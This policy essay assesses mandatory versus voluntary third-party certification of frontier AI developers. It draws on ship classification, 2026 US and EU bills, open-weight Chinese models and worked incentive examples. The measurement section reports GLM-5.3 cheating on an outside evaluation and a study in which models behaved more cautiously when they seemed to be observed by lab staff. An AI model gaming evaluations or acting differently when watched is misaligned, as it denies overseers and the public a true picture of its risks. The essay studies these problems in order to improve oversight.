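Some companies could escape the IVO requirement. King points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue, and would then not count as very large. He also criticises a rule that lets the government raise the computing threshold but never lower it, since future developers may need less computing power to build an equally dangerous model. The duty to hire an IVO would also start only after the government had licensed one with room for clients, so it would never start if no applicant qualified.

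### From the June draft to the Anthropic draft

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft's most disputed feature, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have blocked certain state AI laws for three years. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing this. The sponsors spent seven weeks narrowing the bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

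In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Trahan then revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the new version.

| Version | Who would assess the biggest developers | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | Licensed IVOs, twice a year | Blocks state laws on developing AI models for three years |
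| July 2026 bill | Licensed IVOs, at least twice a year | Blocks state rules on frontier audits and incident reports, including those of Illinois |
| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Evaluators without a licence | Blocks the same state laws, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
| Revised bill, December 2026 | IVOs | Leaves stronger state laws in force |

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could not refuse assessment, but it could choose almost anyone to do it. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators would certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." Developers could then shop for a lenient certifier, with no accreditor to prevent it. The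 White House accord has the same fault, but the draft would write that fault into law and remove state rules that might have corrected it.

To block a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

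Requiring a court's approval to suspend a model could stop an official from using that power to punish a company for its politics. Hashim, who is very critical of Anthropic's draft, accepts that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted Anthropic. The July bill instead relies on time limits and later court review, which seems better suited to an emergency. Hashim also considers the draft's rules on company security and on models that escape control better than the FRONTIER Act's. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws.

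None of these federal proposals is law. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. The bill also competes with other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would impose licensing by requiring approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

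### Could a developer just pay the fine?

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion earns an extra $200 million by releasing a model six months earlier than its own safety framework allows. The table shows the most it could owe for a first violation, assuming officials count one violation a day under the FRONTIER Act and the early release also breaches the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Does early release pay? |
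|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | About $180 million | Yes, narrowly |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | Only if the chance of the full fine is below 13% |

Illinois can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million, too little to change the developer's decision here. The state's audit would affect the developer mainly by publicising the violation, which customers, journalists and people suing the developer could use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply, which would matter more than the fine. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter, but regulators seldom impose it. If the likely fine were $300 million, the developer would hold back only if it put the chance of paying above two in three. An order to withdraw the model from Europe would be harder to treat as a business expense.

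### Why these laws work like port inspection

A developer can choose where to register its company and train its models, but it has to follow the rules wherever its customers are. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU, and the Illinois law to anyone who operates one in Illinois. A developer that moves to a country with lax rules therefore still has to follow European rules for its European customers. If these laws covered only local companies, such a country could attract developers as Panama once attracted ship registrations.

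This gives big markets far more influence than small ones. Suppose a law requires changes that would cost a developer $200 million a year. A developer that earns $2 billion a year in the EU would make them, but one that earns $50 million in a small country would leave. A small country or state can therefore demand a cheap audit, but perhaps not an expensive delay. However, people anywhere can read what a developer publishes to comply with one state's law. DLA Piper expects the state laws to have national effects for this reason. A bank in Texas, for example, will be able to read an audit summary published to comply with Illinois law.

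Port officers can't inspect a ship that never enters their port, and a law about selling models does little to control a model that a developer uses only inside the company. The EU's Act largely exempts models used purely for internal purposes. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, but by regulating how a developer runs its business, which is closer to what a flag state does. A developer could escape it by leaving the United States and giving up its American customers.

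### The case for leaving entry voluntary

Voluntary schemes can start sooner. The companies in the White House accord promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing it, while Illinois will wait almost 18 months after the governor's signature. The FRONTIER Act could take longer still. If it became law in March 2027, the government would have until about the end of August to write the licensing rules. If the government then licensed the first IVO in January 2028, developers could wait until January 2029 to hire one. By then they will probably have replaced their current models several times.

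Standards are also unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. If a legislature required a poor test, every developer could have to spend money on it, and the results could give the public false confidence. Under a voluntary scheme, certifiers can try different tests and drop the bad ones.

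Assessment can be compulsory without losing the flexibility that supporters of private assessment claim for it. The FRONTIER Act would make assessment compulsory for the biggest developers and still let IVOs propose their own methods. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued in June that private IVOs are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", but that argument concerns who writes the tests and doesn't address whether developers may refuse them.

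### The case for compulsion

A developer with poor safeguards would stay out of a voluntary scheme because it would expect to fail. The owners of worn-out coal ships stayed out in the 1870s for the same reason.

Requiring safety measures by law can also make them cheaper for each developer. Suppose $150 million of the $200 million that a delay cost in the earlier examples was business lost to rivals that did not wait. If the law made every rival wait, the delay would cost only $50 million. A firm that gained $180 million from certification, as in the first of those examples, would then stay certified. A developer might therefore sincerely support a law that requires it to do something it would not do alone. The saving depends on the law covering all serious rivals, including foreign ones.

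The shortage of evaluators can support arguments for or against a legal requirement. If every developer had to hire an evaluator next year, some would have to accept poor ones or pay very high prices. But few people will start an audit firm for a handful of clients who can leave at any time, and a legal requirement would give such firms a reason to hire and train staff.

The case for requiring developers to be assessed looks stronger than the case for requiring any particular test. Speed is the best reason to use voluntary schemes in the meantime, but uncertainty about standards is a reason to let the standards change, not to let developers avoid assessment. Compulsion would also encourage developers to shop for lenient certifiers, which makes accreditation more important. Under New York's bill, developers could choose any financially independent verifier until the end of 2028, but only a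 state-accredited one after that. The state would have to review its rules every year.

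## How a frontier developer differs from a shipowner

A port can turn away an uncertified ship because the ship has to dock to unload. A developer can serve its model from computers in another country, or publish the weights for anyone to download. When customers pay to use a model on the developer's own computers, a government can fine the developer or forbid local firms to buy from it. If the weights are public, customers run their own copies, and the developer may not know who they are.

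### Models that anyone can download

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best of them on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability is Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which scores as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so Zhipu is a frontier developer, at least on hacking.

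The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March, the site Hugging Face had more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. These derivatives have no equivalent of a ship's permanent identification number.

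Withdrawing a certificate from an open-weight model would achieve little, because the developer can't recall the copies. Users can also change them, and the committee reports that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. A developer that gives its weights away also has less revenue to lose when buyers insist on a certificate, although some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

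Open weights make one part of certification easier because outsiders can test the model without the developer's permission. *NIST's UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities (2026)* describes how British and American government institutes jointly assessed another Chinese model. The American institute later judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests but failed against Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so their comparison with Claude calls for more caution than the American institute's finding. None of these tests could show how well Zhipu protects its unreleased models or responds to accidents.

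### What the restrictions on Chinese models reward

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology, but private businesses and individuals can still use them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect the order to influence software firms and cloud providers too. This is plausible because a firm with federal customers may not want to maintain a separate version of its product for them.

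The US government has been more hesitant about the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhipu is on the list, but anyone can still download its model GLM-5.3.

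Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two proposals that would go further. A House bill would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and others. It would also cover derivatives, including those made by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). That would formally close the renaming loophole, but officials would still have to work out where a model came from.

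These measures give a Chinese developer no reason to seek certification, because they depend on who made the model. A developer that passed the strictest audit would still be shut out, like a seaworthy tanker on a sanctions list. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues for putting Chinese models through the same mandatory safety tests as any others. A government could place that duty on the American company that runs the model, which has customers and assets that courts can reach. The duty would have much less effect on a criminal who runs a copy at home.

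Chip controls could give governments influence that they lack over published weights. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November the US restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and required licences for five more countries. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American developers are also clamping down on methods their Chinese rivals have relied on. If chip sellers could supply only certified developers, even a developer with no Western customers would have a reason to certify. The November rule isn't designed for that, and no chip rule can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

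### A certifier with five possible clients

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. With so few, a journalist can find out which ones have refused certification, whereas the British government of 1875 couldn't count its unclassed ships. A frontier developer that opts out will therefore attract more attention than a shipowner who does, and its reputation will suffer more.

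A large classification society can lose an owner with 20 ships with little effect on its income. A certifier of frontier AI with five equal clients would get 20 per cent of its fees from each, more than the 10 or 15 per cent that other professions treat as a threat to independence. If the five divided their business between two certifiers, each client would account for an even larger share of its certifier's fees.

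One remedy would be for an outside body to collect the fees and assign the auditors, so that a developer couldn't punish a strict auditor by taking its money elsewhere. Khan suggests that because there are so few labs, the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new private industry could. Government assessors would not need to please clients, but they might face pressure from politicians who wanted a particular company's model released.

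### Too few accidents to learn from

Marine insurers can compare the loss rates of different groups of ships because ships sink every year. The worst AI accidents may be too rare for such comparisons. Suppose five developers each went ten years without a catastrophe, or 50 developer-years in total. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the yearly risk for each developer could still be as high as 6 per cent (3 ÷ 50). Even if the risk stayed constant, showing that it was below 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 600 years for five developers.

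There is too little data on AI catastrophes to show whether certification prevents them. Reports of smaller incidents would help, but they could predict catastrophes as poorly as ship detentions predict serious accidents at sea. The lack of data makes any particular standard harder to justify, but it also makes it more important to inspect safeguards directly rather than wait for accidents.

### Certificates that go out of date

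A ship can go five years between its most demanding surveys, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically if any assumption stops being true. A major release or a serious incident would prompt a new review.

If an assessment takes eight weeks and the developer updates its model every two, the certificate describes a model that is four versions old when it is issued. This is a bigger problem for certificates that cover a model than for those that cover a company's practices, such as who can approve a release, because practices change more slowly. However, a certifier can run the same automated tests on every new version of a model, which is faster than remeasuring a tanker's hull.

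### Danger before release

A half-built tanker has no cargo to spill, but several of the 2026 break-ins began while developers were still testing their models.

Market access has little influence while a model isn't for sale, because customers can't refuse to buy it. It would have more if the certificate covered the whole company and customers rejected all the products of a developer that hid its internal models. Liability works better for such models. If a model damages a hospital's records during testing, the hospital can sue the developer even if the model was never on sale, and an insurer that might have to pay has a reason to ask about the tests.

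### Can assessors measure what they would certify?

A ship surveyor can measure the thickness of a steel plate in millimetres, but Khan finds no agreed way to measure two of the main dangers that OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law covers. One is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI proposed that the government work out the methods later with the companies it would measure.

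Assessors can already compare models' hacking skills and check how a company stores its weights. But Khan says evaluators have not agreed on methods, even for cyberattacks and biological weapons. High scores can also mislead. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 got some of its correct answers in an outside evaluation by cheating.

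Models may also behave differently for an assessor, whereas a ship's hull stays the same when a surveyor inspects it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August study by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks but varied who they seemed to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason for longer when that person seemed to be an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, so they don't discredit every test. But some older models revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to spot.

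Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants assessors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't help to anticipate new problems. Assessors probably need both samples and tests, since tests can cover dangers that no customer has yet encountered.

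An imperfect test can still be useful. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test fails 60 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. It fails 12 dangerous models and 8 safe ones. Of the 80 that pass, 8 are dangerous, so a certified model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, compared with 20 per cent before testing. But 40 per cent of the failed models were safe, and their developers would have good reason to resent a long delay. Nobody yet knows the error rates of tests for loss of control in real models.

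A test also has to cover the right things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

### How much do assessors get to see?

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described the lowest of their four assurance levels as the peak of current practice. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. He said Anthropic would give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams and let them publish their findings. The company could remove sensitive security, legal or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

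Chiodo told Krywko that this right to remove material would defeat the purpose. He also said that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Yet auditors who work beside the staff may come to like them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". AI certifiers with enough staff could rotate them, as Lloyd's Register did. But Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which would make the shortage of assessors worse.

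Assessors also need time. Under OpenAI's proposal, a government body would have to evaluate a model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could release the model anyway if the evaluation was late. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the evaluator's capacity. Anthropic published a rival plan eight days later that would let the government block or reverse a release.

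### Would an invented developer stay certified?

These differences affect both sides of the staying-in condition, under which a firm keeps its certificate only if the audit and the required changes cost no more than going without one. Suppose a developer that cares only about profit is about to launch a new model, and its certifier demands changes and a delay of known length. All the figures in this example are invented.

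- The audit costs $5 million and the changes cost $15 million.
- Each month of delay costs $40 million in sales that the developer never recovers.
- A rival that has no certificate launches on time. Each month it takes customers who would have brought the developer another $20 million in profit.
- Giving up the certificate would cost $30 million in lost reputation.
- A liability shield, where there is one, saves $150 million. Otherwise courts treat certified and uncertified developers alike.
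- Where the law requires insurance, every developer must buy $1 billion of cover. It costs $40 million with a certificate and $100 million without, so the certificate saves $60 million.
- Where a major market is closed to uncertified developers, the developer would lose $300 million in profit that it could not replace elsewhere.

The total cost of staying certified is $20 million plus $60 million for each month of delay.

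| Setting | Value of the certificate | One month ($80 million) | Three months ($200 million) | Six months ($380 million) | Longest delay it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added incentive | $30 million | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | 5 days |
| Liability shield | $180 million | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | 2.7 months |
| Required insurance | $90 million | Stays | Leaves | Leaves | 1.2 months |
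| Loss of a major market | $330 million | Stays | Stays | Leaves | 5.2 months |
| Required insurance and loss of a market | $390 million | Stays | Stays | Stays | 6.2 months |

If the delay is three months instead of one, neither the shield nor required insurance alone keeps the developer in. At six months, the lost market alone doesn't either, and only the combination does, by a margin of $10 million. The insurance figure is generous because it assumes $1 billion of cover, more than three times what OpenAI reportedly had. With $300 million of cover at the same rates, the certificate would save $18 million on premiums, and the developer would reject a six-month delay in every setting.

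Removing the rival changes two of the fifteen results. A month's delay would then cost $40 million, so a three-month delay would cost $140 million in total and a six-month delay $260 million. The developer would accept a three-month delay to keep its shield and a six-month delay to keep its market. The effect would be much the same if the rival joined the scheme and had to wait as well.

Closing a market to uncertified developers also stops an uncertified rival from taking customers there. If a quarter of the customers the rival would otherwise take were in that market, a six-month delay would cost the developer $350 million instead of $380 million, which is still more than the certificate's value of $330 million. But if the rival published its model's weights, firms in the closed market might download the model, and the developer would lose those customers too.

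*US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) describes a real delay, though one imposed by a US export restriction rather than a certifier. The restriction stopped Anthropic for two weeks before the company got limited permission to release its Mythos 5 model. The article warns that such restrictions could help Chinese rivals, but it doesn't count lost customers, so the $20 million a month remains a guess. At the invented prices, a two-week delay would cost about $50 million in total, and any of the added incentives would be enough to keep the developer certified.

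A developer might also join a scheme and leave later. Suppose that when it joins, it expects an 80 per cent chance of no delay and a 20 per cent chance of a six-month delay. Its expected cost is $92 million, so it joins to get a $150 million shield. If the certifier then finds a serious fault and demands a six-month delay, the developer leaves. Until then, the scheme would have a full list of members and look successful. Hull insurers' terms make it harder for a shipowner to leave in this way.

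A delay for certification may not reduce the danger a model poses inside the company. If the delay applies only to release, the developer can use the model in-house while it waits, perhaps to help build the next one. That makes the delay easier for the developer to accept, but customers can't object to a model that is used only inside the company.

The results would also change if the developer's business tripled. A month's delay would then cost $180 million, and the closed market would be worth $900 million. The developer would accept a three-month delay to keep that market, but it would no longer accept even one month for the shield unless it also faced more lawsuits.
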